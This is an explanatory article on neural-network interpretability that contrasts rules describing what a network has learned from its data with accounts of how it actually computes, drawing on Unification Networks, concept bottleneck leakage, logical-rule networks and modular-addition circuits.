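# Explaining the data a network has captured versus explaining how the network uses it

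## Describing what a network has learned and explaining how it computes

A neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. The inputs represent something like an image, a sentence or a patient's test results, and the outputs represent an answer, such as a label or the probability of each possible next word. Layers of small units connect the inputs to the outputs. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by a coefficient called a weight, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sum and passes on the result. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the units' values, called activations, change with the input.

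A network's weights are millions or billions of numbers that start out random. A training algorithm adjusts them over many examples so that the network's answers move closer to the right ones. Engineers choose the layout, the data and the training procedure, but no one chooses the weights. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

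Anyone with access to a network can print out its weights and activations, but these explain very little on their own. Researchers therefore try to extract an abstraction, which is a compact description that covers many individual examples, such as a rule, a feature or a law. Some search the activations for a quantity that rises and falls with a recognisable concept. Others fit a short formula to the network's answers, or build the network so that one part of it displays a rule in readable form. Each method produces a sentence or an equation that a person can follow, but whether it explains the network depends on what it describes.

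### What a description can be right about

Suppose researchers study a network that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, and they arrive at the rule "a review containing the word *awful* is negative". The rule may be true of the data, which they can check from the reviews alone. It may also match the network's outputs, which they can check by running the network on reviews containing the word and seeing whether it always answers "negative".

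A stronger claim is that the network's computation depends on the word, so that changing the information about the word inside the network changes the output in the expected way. A network could match the rule perfectly and still fail this test. For example, people who write *awful* might also use a lot of exclamation marks, and the network might count those instead.

When a network makes mistakes, a formula that reproduces them describes the network's answers well but the data badly, and a correct rule does the reverse. When the network is accurate, a formula that describes one well also describes the other, and this is when people most easily conclude that the network uses the formula. A very small example is enough to show that this conclusion does not follow.

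### Two inputs that always agree

Suppose a model takes two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 or 1. In the data, the inputs are always equal, and the label is their shared value. Model A outputs x1, model B outputs x2, and model C outputs the average of the two.

| Input (x1, x2) | Occurs in the data | Label | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
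| (1, 1) | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | no | – | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | no | – | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

All three models are perfect on the data. The statement "the label equals x1" is true in every case and predicts every answer the models give there. As an account of what each model's computation depends on, it is right for A, half right for C, and wrong for B, which never uses x1. More data would not help distinguish the models, because every new example would be a copy of one of the first two rows.

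The data determine the sum of the model's weights but not how that sum is divided between them. When both inputs have the same value x, a model of the form w1·x1 + w2·x2 outputs (w1 + w2)·x, so it is perfect on the data exactly when w1 + w2 = 1. Models A, B and C have the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5), but (5, −4) would do equally well. Testing a model on the single input (1, 0) reveals w1, because the output equals w1. With the weights (5, −4), the output is 5, which does not appear among the labels.

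Feeding in (1, 0) is an intervention: a deliberate change to an input or an activation, made to see what depends on it. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use the function of model A, with two inputs that always agree, to separate intervening from observing. Say that the two kinds of example are equally common. Someone who picks out the examples with x2 = 1 will observe that model A always outputs 1 there, and 0 wherever x2 = 0, so x2 predicts the output without error. Someone who instead sets x2 to 1, and lets x1 vary as it usually does, gets an average output of one half. Setting x2 to 0 gives one half again. In the notation of causal inference, where "do" marks a value that the experimenter has imposed,

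E[f | x2 = 1] = 1, but E[f | do(x2 = 1)] = 1/2.

An experimenter can set x1 and x2 freely in the program, even if they can never differ in reality. Janzing and colleagues answer the objection that this is artificial by distinguishing an object's features in the world from the numbers entered into the program. Those numbers cause the program's output, whatever the causal relations in the world.

Changing the inputs cannot distinguish two models that compute the same outputs in different ways. Suppose a model D first computes half the sum of its inputs, s = (x1 + x2)/2, and half their difference, d = (x1 − x2)/2, and then outputs s + d. The result is always x1, so D agrees with A on all four inputs in the table, including the two that never occur in the data. But if an experimenter sets d to 0 during the computation, D returns the average of the inputs, while A has no d to set. Barez and colleagues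 raise the same problem for research that studies a simpler stand-in for a network, since the two can produce equal outputs without running the same internal algorithm. Formal tests of use therefore generally alter activations inside the model as well as inputs.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

The usual terms for judging an explanation, faithfulness and plausibility, come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion paper on language-processing models. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. A follow-up paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), adds that an explanation can be plausible whether or not it is faithful, and whether or not the model's answer was correct.

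Jacovi and Goldberg warn about a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation of it. If the judge takes the explanation for the program's real reasoning, a convincing but unfaithful one may be the worst possible outcome. They also imagine a system that highlights words in a text to show what the model relied on. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users soon do better with the system because they learn to trust the answer when the highlights look sensible, although no highlight has anything to do with how the model works. An explanation can therefore be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in testing whether it is faithful, because people who could tell by looking would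 already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

Much of the research they surveyed relies on what they call the model assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. This assumption leads to a common measure, fidelity, which is the share of cases in which an explanation that can itself make predictions agrees with the model. A low score is informative, because a rule that gives different answers from the model cannot fully account for it. A high score does not show that the explanation reasons as the model does. Models A and B agree on all the data but reason differently, and A and D reason differently despite agreeing on every possible input. The assumption therefore fails in one direction even for these simple models, since identical predictions do not imply identical reasoning.

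Because an explanation simplifies, it loses information and will be wrong about some input, so Jacovi and Goldberg proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree that may vary by model, task and type of input. "The output equals x1" would then score well for A, badly for B and somewhere between for C. There is still no settled way to assign such scores in general. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that keeps their definition, points out that no one can observe a model's decision process directly. Researchers therefore use substitutes that rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary from one task or model to another.

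### Quine on rules that fit and rules that guide

Philosophers discussed this problem before it arose for networks. In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, Quine (1970) imagines two systems of English grammar that define the same infinite set of sentences. Boys at one Danish school learn English by the first system, boys at another learn it by the second, and they all end up sounding alike. Both systems fit every boy's speech, because both describe it correctly, but each guides only the boys who learned it. Guiding is a matter of cause and effect, and for Quine it requires that the speaker know the rule and be able to state it. Falling bodies fit the law of falling bodies without being guided by it. Quine was suspicious of a third possibility, found in Noam Chomsky's linguistics, that native speakers follow one particular system without being able to state it. He did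 not rule this out, but he wanted to know what evidence could favour one system over another that allows the same sentences. King writes in *Quine and Chomsky* that most philosophers think Chomsky answered Quine, but King disagrees. An image classifier that cannot state any rule is the kind of case Quine was suspicious of. It is easier to investigate than a schoolboy in one respect, because researchers can change a quantity inside it and see what happens to its answer.

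### When the data change

The choice between models A and B makes no practical difference on familiar data, but it matters when x1 and x2 stop varying together. Real networks give many examples of this. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on artificial images in which objects at the centre and at the edge were both relevant to the label. The network reached 100% accuracy on its training images using only the objects at the edge. Although the researchers had written the rule behind the data themselves, they still had to test the network to learn which half of the rule it relied on.

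Language models vary in the same way. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On the standard test, all the copies had accuracies between 83.6% and 84.8%. On sentence pairs with subject and object swapped, where the correct answer is that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%. A description drawn from the standard data would have fit all 100 copies about equally well, so no one could have used it to predict which copies would fail.

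In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data similar to the training data. They distinguish this from a more familiar problem, in which the training data contain misleading patterns. For example, one network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. Because the marks predicted the diagnosis, any network that made the most of those data would have had to use them. When training is underspecified, by contrast, networks that differ only in the random numbers used to start training can fail in different ways. D'Amour and colleagues found this effect in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

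*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to the example of x1 and x2. The networks were 270 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, trained to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. A string could be judged by either of two rules. Under the counting rule, it is valid if it has as many opening as closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones when the string is read from the left. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, and every network reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of that kind. Given strings such as ")(", which satisfy only the counting rule, one cluster of networks accepted nearly all, another rejected most, and a third, smaller one judged them by whether the first bracket was an opening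 one. Judging by the first bracket would have misclassified half of the invalid training strings, so these networks cannot have relied on it there, and looking for rules that held on the training data would not have revealed it.

In the same study, however, Li and colleagues could often predict which rule a network would follow by looking only at its internal activity on familiar strings. Some networks contained components that singled out the places where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones, and those networks usually went on to apply the nesting rule. But when the researchers disabled these components, they found that some types had been working against the nesting rule. An internal pattern can therefore predict a network's behavior without causing it. The predictions also depended on a correlation across a large population of similar networks, which is unavailable to someone with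 only one network to explain.

A general argument in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) also shows that agreement on familiar data offers limited protection against errors on other data. Suppose the average errors of a model and a simpler explanation of it differ by at most a small ε on ordinary data, but the explanation's error exceeds the model's by δ in some rare region. Moving a share (Δ + ε)/δ of the data into that region makes the explanation worse than the model by at least Δ overall. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.5, moving a fifth of the data makes it worse by at least 0.09. The rule "the output equals x1", offered as an explanation of model B, is an extreme case because it has no error when the inputs are equal and is always wrong when they differ.

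Descriptions of the data are still useful. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that whether to explain the model or the data depends on the purpose. A person who has been refused a loan needs to know which inputs the bank's model uses, since changing anything else will not change the decision. A biologist looking for the genes behind a patient's response to a cancer drug wants to understand the disease, which many different models may capture equally well. Facts about the data can also explain why a network came to behave as it does, but, as *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) notes, this does not explain how the network produces that behaviour. It is a mistake to present one kind of description as the other. Cingillioglu and Russo (2019) guarded against this in *Learning Invariants through Soft Unification* by saying that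 the transparency of the rules their network learned applied to the data and not to the model.

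## Unification Networks: readable rules and an unexplained predictor

Anyone who reads enough sentences like "Mary went to the kitchen" can work out that if someone goes somewhere, they are there. This rule replaces particular people and places with variables. Cingillioglu and Russo, at Imperial College London, designed the Unification Network to learn which parts of an example can vary, without anyone marking those parts in advance. They presented it at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2020. The network is named after unification, an operation in logic that makes two expressions match by giving values to variables. For example, setting X to "Mary" and Y to "kitchen" turns "X went to the Y" into "Mary went to the kitchen".

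The network's readable product is an invariant, which is an example with variables in place of its varying parts. Cingillioglu and Russo write each variable as a V followed by the symbol it replaces, as in "V:mary went to the V:kitchen". The answers, however, come from a second component, the predictor, which is an ordinary neural network.

### How soft unification works

A unification function g combines a stored example G with a new example K, and the predictor f turns the combination into an answer. Training usually adjusts g and f together.

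The process begins with one example G from the data. Each symbol s in G has a variableness, ψ(s), a number between 0 and 1 that training adjusts. If ψ(s) is near 0, g keeps the symbol. If it is near 1, g replaces the symbol with something from K.

To find the replacement, g compares the roles of symbols. Each symbol has ordinary features, which are a list of numbers representing the symbol itself, and a separate list of unifying features. The ordinary features of "bernhard" might represent a particular person, for instance, while the unifying features represent the notion of *someone*. Let B hold the unifying features of the symbols in G, with one row per symbol, and let D hold those of the symbols in K. The matching is

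P = softmax(B Dᵀ).

The product B Dᵀ contains a score for every pair of symbols, and the softmax function turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. This is a form of attention, the mechanism that language models use to weigh some words more heavily than others. With C for the ordinary features of K, the product E = PC gives each symbol in G a weighted average of the symbols in K. Finally, g mixes the old symbols with the new ones:

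U = ψE + (1 − ψ)A,

where A holds the ordinary features of G, and each symbol has its own ψ. The predictor f receives U and produces the answer. The unification is "soft" because a symbol can be partly a variable and can match several others at once. This lets the training algorithm improve the matching by small steps.

Cingillioglu and Russo illustrate the procedure with the task of naming the first digit of a sequence. If the invariant is "V:7 4" and the new example is "3 9", the attention step matches 7 with 3 because both come first, and g replaces 7 with 3. The 4 stays because it is not a variable. The predictor receives "3 4" and outputs 3, the right answer for "3 9". In practice, the first position holds a mixture, which would be nine parts 3 to one part 7 if ψ(7) were 0.9 and the match were perfect.

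The network could get the same answer by making both digits variables. Then g would pass "3 9" to the predictor unchanged, and the invariant "V:7 V:4" would describe any pair of digits at all. To prevent this, Cingillioglu and Russo add a penalty to the prediction error that training minimises:

τ · Σ ψ(s), with τ = 0.1.

Turning a constant fully into a variable adds 0.1 to the total, so it is worthwhile only if the prediction error falls by more than that. The 7 has to vary, because otherwise f would receive the same input every time. The penalty pushes ψ for the 4 towards 0, because the 4 doesn't need to vary.

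### How often the invariants were right

For some of their tests, Cingillioglu and Russo generated the data themselves: sequences of four digits, three-by-three grids of digits, and short logic programs of twelve kinds. They therefore knew which invariants to expect. For the task of naming the first digit in a sequence, the expected invariant was a variable followed by three constants. They treated every symbol whose ψ exceeded a threshold as a variable and counted the learned invariants that exactly matched the expected ones.

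| Data | Training | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| Digit sequences | up to 1,000 examples per task | 18 of 20 |
| Digit sequences | up to 50 examples per task | 18 of 20 |
| Grids | up to 1,000 examples per task | 13 of 20 |
| Grids | up to 50 examples per task | 14 of 20 |
| Logic programs | weak supervision (answers only) | 7 of 36 |
| Logic programs | strong supervision (answers and relevant lines) | 23 of 36 |

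The Unification Network was also tested on bAbI, a standard benchmark with 20 kinds of question about short, computer-generated stories. With one invariant and strong supervision, meaning the network was shown which sentences matter, its mean error was 5.1%, compared with 6.7% for a similar memory network without unification. With weak supervision, the Unification Network's error rose to 18.8%, because it often tried to unify sentences irrelevant to the question. Each of its task scores was the best of three runs.

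One reviewer asked Cingillioglu and Russo for the table of exact matches because it "determines if the network is essentially using the proposed idea" or gets its improvements some other way. The area chair recommended accepting their paper after they promised an analysis of this kind. But the table compares each invariant with the pattern that generated the data, so it cannot settle the reviewer's question. In Quine's terms, an exact match shows that the invariant fits the data but leaves open whether it guides the predictor.

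In the task of finding a repeated digit, one network learned the invariant "V:3 V:3 5 V:6", in which the 6 is a variable although it is irrelevant to the answer. Cingillioglu and Russo found that networks with extra or misplaced variables still bound them to the necessary symbols and did just as well, so the accuracy of the answers is a poor measure of the invariant's quality.

### What the invariants leave out

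Some bAbI questions are about time. In an example from Cingillioglu and Russo, Bill went to the school "this morning" and journeyed to the park "yesterday", and the question is where Bill was before the school. The network made "morning" a variable, along with "bill" and "school", and its error on the task was only 0.1%. To answer such questions, f has to account for the order of events, but the invariant doesn't show how. Cingillioglu and Russo suggest that f might look before or after a certain point depending on which word replaces "morning". A reader could not work out from the invariant what f would do with "afternoon" in that position.

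The predictor has to do even more when questions have yes-or-no answers. The invariant for "is V:sandra in the V:bathroom" picks out a person and a place, but the answer doesn't appear in the story, so f must somehow compare the question with what happened. In one run on this task, "bathroom" was the only variable, and the attention step bound it to both "john" and "kitchen". The position therefore held a blend of a person and a room, although a reader would naturally interpret "V:bathroom" as "some room".

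An invariant can also suggest the wrong rule. Cingillioglu and Russo point out that "V:8 5 2 2" could serve for naming the *last* digit of a sequence. Given "1 6 3 7", g could match the 8 with the 7 and pass "7 5 2 2" to the predictor, which would then just output the first digit. The answer would be correct every time, yet the invariant seems to imply that the first digit determines the last. The real rule would be in the unifying features, which match the invariant's first digit with the sequence's last, and in the predictor, which has learned to output the first digit.

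Before adding the penalty, Cingillioglu and Russo noticed that some networks turned extra words into variables and bound them all to the same value. One result was "bathroom bathroom to the bathroom", from which f correctly answered "bathroom". A predictor can answer correctly from this string without representing anything about people or movement. The penalty made the invariants look more like the rule a person would give, but it affected f only indirectly.

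The hardest example to explain comes from the logic programs. The stored example had a predicate with two arguments, w and e, and the new one had a predicate with one argument, q. Both w and e became variables and matched q. This should have made p(q) and p(q, q) hard to tell apart, although they mean different things in logic. Cingillioglu and Russo speculate that the network encoded the difference in the values of ψ, which were 0.037 for w and 0.042 for e. By the formula for U, the first position held 3.7% of q and 96.3% of w, and the second held 4.2% of q and 95.8% of e. If they are right, the predictor depended on a difference that is lost when both symbols are written with a V.

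In all these examples, f can compensate for whatever g produces, because the two train together. Cingillioglu and Russo found that the invariants were more consistent in the story networks, where they trained f alone for the first 40 passes through the data. They suggest that freezing f while g learns might improve the invariants further. Freezing f would not make it any easier to understand, though.

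### Being on the path to the answer

Cingillioglu and Russo conclude that "this transparency is not of the model f but of the data". They regard the rule "If someone goes somewhere then they are there" as an approximation to the pattern behind the examples, though it may look like an explanation of the network's reasoning. They also warn against assuming that a network with the variable "V:mary" has learned the idea of *someone*.

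Elsewhere, though, they claim more for the invariants. Earlier researchers had argued from a memory network's correct answers that it could discover patterns such as "(X, dropped, Y)". Cingillioglu and Russo object that no one knew whether that network had learned the pattern or was using it. They write that their own design presents such patterns openly while "ensuring their utility through g".

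The case for this claim is good in the digit and grid networks, where the new example reaches f only through U and enters U only in proportion to ψ. If every ψ were 0, U would be the same for every new example, and so would the answer to any given task. A network that performs well must therefore be using its variables in some way. This is better evidence than a match between a rule and a network's outputs. The guarantee is weaker in the story networks because g operates inside f, and f also processes the new story to decide which sentences to unify.

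Even in the digit networks, the guarantee applies to the numbers in U and not to the printed invariant. The formula for ψ never gives exactly 0, so every constant contains a little of the new example. For bAbI, Cingillioglu and Russo set the threshold at 0.1, so a word with a ψ of 0.09 would appear as a constant even though nearly a tenth of its position came from the new story. In the logic programs, however, they counted 0.037 as a variable. A reviewer of their paper doubted that values around 0.03 show that the network has selected a variable. The reviewer also thought that, unlike in logic, two occurrences of one variable might take different values.

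So the network uses its variables, but how it uses them remains open. One could start to find out by varying the word in the "morning" position, keeping everything else fixed and recording what f does. Cingillioglu and Russo mention a result of this kind from another story, where changing "travelled" to "went" doesn't affect the answer but changing "left" to "picked" in "John left the football" does. The verb matters because it determines whether John is dropping the football or picking it up. This result identifies a word the answer depends on, but it doesn't explain the steps by which f gets from the verb to the football's location.

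### Concept bottleneck models

Concept bottleneck models have a similar layout, except that people choose what the readable layer should contain. An encoder predicts a set of named concepts from the input, such as whether a bird has black wings, and a second network predicts the label, such as the species, from those concepts. The training data include the correct concepts and label for each input. A user can look at the predicted concepts, correct one that is wrong and see how the predicted label changes.

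Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, distinguish hard concepts, which are either 0 or 1, from soft ones, which can take any value in between. Models with soft concepts often learn both tasks jointly, by minimising

λ · (concept error) + (label error).

When λ is small, training can make the concept values slightly worse if doing so produces better labels. The concepts may then carry information unrelated to their names, which is known as leakage.

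Parisini and colleagues demonstrate this with a label that is 1 when either of two concepts is present, so y = c1 OR c2. In a model trained with λ = 0.01, the predicted value of the first concept was a strong predictor of both the label and the second concept. This can happen if, for example, the encoder gives the first concept a value of 0.9 when it is present, and when it is absent, 0.4 if the second concept is present and 0.1 if it is not. Rounding these values always gives the right answer for the first concept, but the label predictor can ignore the second concept's value and output 1 whenever the first value is above 0.25.

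Leakage can be measured using mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If each concept is present half the time, independently of the other, the label has an uncertainty of 0.81 bits. Knowing the true value of the first concept removes 0.31 bits, but the values 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9 remove all 0.81. Parisini and colleagues call the extra 0.5 bits concepts-task leakage. They call it interconcept leakage when a predicted concept contains too much information about another concept.

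They describe how this could harm a patient. Suppose a model recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not on the list of concepts, so during training the value for tumour grade may come to encode evidence of spread as well. A doctor who corrects the grade will then also change what the model has encoded about spread, and the recommendation may change for reasons unrelated to the grade.

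Leakage can occur even when a model's concepts are accurate. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) points out that, when there is leakage, a predicted value can no longer be interpreted as the probability that the concept is present. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes a way to detect leakage in concepts that may look correct. Researchers train one simple classifier to predict the label from the true concepts and another to predict it from the model's concepts, starting with those least related to the label. If the second classifier performs better, the model's concepts must contain information that the true concepts don't.

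*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) discusses one remedy, rounding the concepts to 0 or 1 before predicting the label. In the example above, both 0.1 and 0.4 become 0, which removes the leakage. Concept embedding models do the opposite and represent each concept by a long list of numbers. Parisini and colleagues found that these models' high accuracy comes mainly from the extra information the lists carry about the label.

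However, a low leakage score does not show that a model uses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, training each one once. Concepts-task leakage was 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model, 0.098 for a concept embedding model and 0.108 for a probabilistic version. The fourth design, ECBM, scored only 0.0017 because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts. Its concepts therefore do not explain how it reaches its answer.

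To find out whether a model uses its concepts, researchers have to change them. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) ranked the concepts behind each prediction by how much they contributed. In one test, accuracy was 79.2% when only the top three concepts were kept, compared with 54.9% for three chosen at random from those that supported the prediction. Removing the top three reduced accuracy to 12.9%, while removing random ones reduced it to 47.8%. The model's answers clearly depended on the top-ranked concepts. But if the "black wings" concept also carries hidden information about the species, this test will count the effect of that information as an effect of the wings.

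*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is desirable because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. The main example is a bird classifier with 22 named concepts and 500 unnamed activations. It identified 73.3% of birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for a model restricted to the 22 concepts, and the two models predicted the concepts about equally well. The label predictors were weighted sums, so Espinosa Zarlenga could compare the five most important inputs for each species. On average, the two models shared 4.31 of the five, compared with 4.45 for two copies of the restricted model.

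This similarity depended on an extra term in the larger model's training, which measured the label error after every predicted concept was replaced with its true value. Without this term, the overlap fell to 2.01, and correcting the concepts did not improve the labels. Adding the term did not make the concepts less accurate. Two models can thus have equally good concept layers while only one uses them properly, so Espinosa Zarlenga treats the response to corrections as a property of both the label predictor and the concepts.

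Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that the larger model's explanations are partial, but argues that a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either if its list of concepts is incomplete. This confuses explaining a bird's species with explaining the model's answer. Twenty-two concepts may be too few to account for the species, but if a model uses only those concepts and a weighted sum, they do account for its answer, including its mistakes. The larger model may well be the better classifier, but its concepts explain less of what it does because part of its answer comes from unnamed activations.

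### Predictors made of logical rules

Cingillioglu and Russo (2021) took a more direct approach in *pix2rule*, a network that learns logical rules from images. Here the rule is meant to be the predictor. Each unit in the final layers behaves like a logical AND or OR and computes

ŷ = tanh(Σ wᵢxᵢ + β), where β = δ(max|wᵢ| − Σ|wᵢ|).

True inputs are 1 and false ones are −1, and tanh squeezes the result to between −1 and 1. Setting δ to 1 gives an AND. With two inputs whose weights are both 6, β is 6 − 12 = −6. If both inputs are true, the sum is 12 − 6 = 6, and the output is close to 1. If only one is true, the sum is −6, and the output is close to −1. Setting δ to −1 changes β to 6, so one true input is enough, which makes the unit an OR. A negative weight means "not". A layer of ANDs followed by a layer of ORs can express any rule of the form "this and this, or that and that".

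After training, researchers can write the rule down. In the method *Neural DNF-MT* (2025) describes, they treat any output above 0 as true and any other output as false, drop the small weights, and round the rest to 6 or −6. If the network performs as well after rounding, the rule gives the steps this part of the network uses to turn its inputs into answers. An invariant from a Unification Network does not give these steps for f.

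However, the rounding often goes wrong. *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models* (Baugh, Perreault and colleagues, 2025), which Russo also co-wrote, gives the example of an AND unit with weights −6, −2, −2, 2 and −6. The best single rule that rounding can produce is "not a1, not a2, not a3, a4 and not a5", which requires all five conditions. The unit's β is 6 − 18 = −12, so if every condition holds, the sum is 18 − 12 = 6. If one of the three conditions with small weights fails, the sum is still 2, which counts as true. The unit therefore requires both conditions with weights of −6 but only at least two of the other three, so the single rule gives the wrong answer for 3 of the 32 possible inputs.

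Baugh and colleagues solve this problem by splitting such a unit into several smaller ones, each with its own rule. In this example, three rules reproduce the original unit exactly. They measured the effect with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both a classifier's false alarms and its misses. On a mushroom classification task, rounding had lowered the score by 0.316, and splitting reduced that loss to 0.029. Splitting also reduced the loss on eight of the other nine datasets. The exception was a forest cover dataset, where an ordinary neural network first had to produce the true-or-false inputs. The time needed for splitting grows exponentially with the number of inputs a unit uses.

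The remaining errors occur because the network uses how strongly each unit responds, as well as whether the response counts as true or false. A label predictor can similarly use the difference between 0.1 and 0.4 in a concept that is absent either way. Baugh and colleagues describe an OR unit that receives −0.52 from one AND unit and 0.54 from another. Its output is 0.17, which counts as true. When they replace the inputs with −1 and 1, the output becomes −0.70, which counts as false, even though the truth value of each input is unchanged. In logical networks, at least, the loss of accuracy after rounding gives some indication of how much the written rule leaves out.

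Even an exact rule needs inputs that people can understand. When the data are images, pix2rule and its successors use an ordinary neural network to turn pixels into the true-or-false statements that the rules combine, and Baugh and colleagues note that these statements are not readable in themselves. For tables of numbers, they propose statements of the form "this feature is greater than this value", with the value learned in training, but this does not help with images. In *Logic of Hypotheses* (2025), networks learned rules about three-by-three grids in which images of handwritten digits stood for X, O and blank squares. Four runs produced a completely correct formula, but to find out what its symbols meant, the researchers still had to check which digits each of the image network's output units responded to.

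## Modular addition: one exact rule, several algorithms

Many researchers study modular addition because they choose the rule themselves and so do not have to extract it from the network's data. Clocks use this arithmetic. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because 9 + 5 = 14, and dividing 14 by 12 leaves a remainder of 2. In general, (a + b) mod p is the remainder after dividing a + b by p. This rule accounts for every example in the data, and a small network can learn to get them all right. But the rule does not explain how the network computes its answers. The network could memorise an answer for every pair, or add the numbers and subtract p when the total is p or more.

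In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 59 and found that they used two less obvious methods. Both begin by arranging the numbers in a circle.

### Adding angles and averaging points

A transformer first converts each number into a vector, a list of coordinates that training adjusts. In many of these networks, the vectors formed circles, like the hours on a dial. On a 12-hour dial, each hour takes up 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. The point at angle x has coordinates (cos x, sin x).

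The clock algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had already described, adds the angles. The total is 270 + 150 = 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60, and 60 degrees is the position of 2. Because the network has coordinates and not angles, it has to use trigonometric identities:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.

The coordinates of 9 are (0, −1) and those of 5 are (−0.87, 0.5). The identities give (0.5, 0.87), the point at 60 degrees. Every term multiplies a coordinate of one number by a coordinate of the other, and a transformer can compute these products with its attention mechanism.

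The pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. The midpoint of 9 and 5 is (−0.43, −0.25), which is at 210 degrees and has a length (distance from the centre) of 0.5. Its angle is halfway between 270 and 150, so doubling it gives their sum, 420 degrees, which is again the position of 2. All the midpoints for one answer lie on a line through the centre, and the points nearest that line form two opposite slices of the circle, which give the algorithm its name.

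The slices come in pairs because the midpoint can be on either side of the dial. For 1 + 1 it is at 30 degrees and for 7 + 7 it is at 210, but the answer to both is 2. The network therefore needs an operation that treats opposite points alike. Taking absolute values does this, and a network's ordinary units can do it easily. Zhong and colleagues point out that

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t,

so a network can double an angle approximately without multiplying anything. With this formula and a similar one for sin 2t, the midpoint of 9 and 5 ends up at about 63 degrees, which is still closer to 2 than to any other hour.

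### How the difference gives the pizza away

The midpoint of two neighbouring hours is near the edge of the dial, but the midpoint of two opposite hours is the centre, which has no angle to double.

| Sum | Difference | Angle of midpoint | Length of midpoint | Doubled angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 + 7 | 0 | 210° | 1 | 60° |
| 8 + 6 | 2 | 210° | 0.87 | 60° |
| 9 + 5 | 4 | 210° | 0.5 | 60° |
| 10 + 4 | 6 | none | 0 | none |

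The answer is 2 in every row, but the pizza algorithm's confidence in it falls as the difference grows. A network gives each possible answer c a score, called a logit, and outputs the answer with the highest score. If w is the angle between consecutive numbers, the scores are

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor in the pizza formula is the length of the midpoint. For 9 + 5, the correct answer scores 1 under the clock formula and 0.5 under the pizza formula, and its lead over the neighbouring answers, 1 and 3, falls from 0.13 to 0.07. For 10 + 4, the pizza formula gives every answer a score of 0.

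Real networks get around this by using several circles with different spacings. In one network that Zhong and colleagues examined, each circle had 59 places, and consecutive numbers were 17 places apart on one circle, 3 on another and 44 on a third. Two numbers that differ by 26 are almost opposite on the circle with a spacing of 17, where their midpoint has a length of only 0.03. On the circle with a spacing of 3, its length is 0.53. The network adds the scores from all the circles, so one circle can compensate when another fails.

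A network of either type can therefore be right every time, so its answers alone don't show which algorithm it used. Zhong and colleagues compared a standard transformer with one whose attention they had fixed so that it could only add the two vectors. The score of the correct answer depended strongly on a − b in the network with fixed attention, as the pizza formula predicts, but not in the standard transformer.

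They also measured how the scores respond to a small change in each number's vector. Averaging treats both vectors the same way, so the two responses should match. With multiplication, the effect of changing one vector depends on the other, so the responses should generally differ. On a scale where 100% is a perfect match, the result was 99.4% for the network with fixed attention and 33.4% for the standard transformer.

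Removing circles from the networks gave further evidence. With only one circle left, the accuracy of the network with fixed attention fell to 32.8%, and it was always wrong at particular values of a − b. With three left, its accuracy was 91.4%. The standard transformer was still perfect with three circles, and its errors with one did not depend on a − b.

For each of the three circles, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores of the network with fixed attention, while the clock formula explained about 75%. Without the pizza formula for comparison, 75% might have seemed a reasonable result for the clock formula.

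Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with attention strengths between fixed and standard. Networks with strong attention tended to learn the clock and those with weak attention the pizza, with a fairly sharp switch between them, although all the networks compared were perfectly accurate on held-out examples. But only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy passed a strict test for circular vectors. In others, the vectors formed lines or complicated curves in three dimensions, most of which they left unexplained.

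### One algorithm or two?

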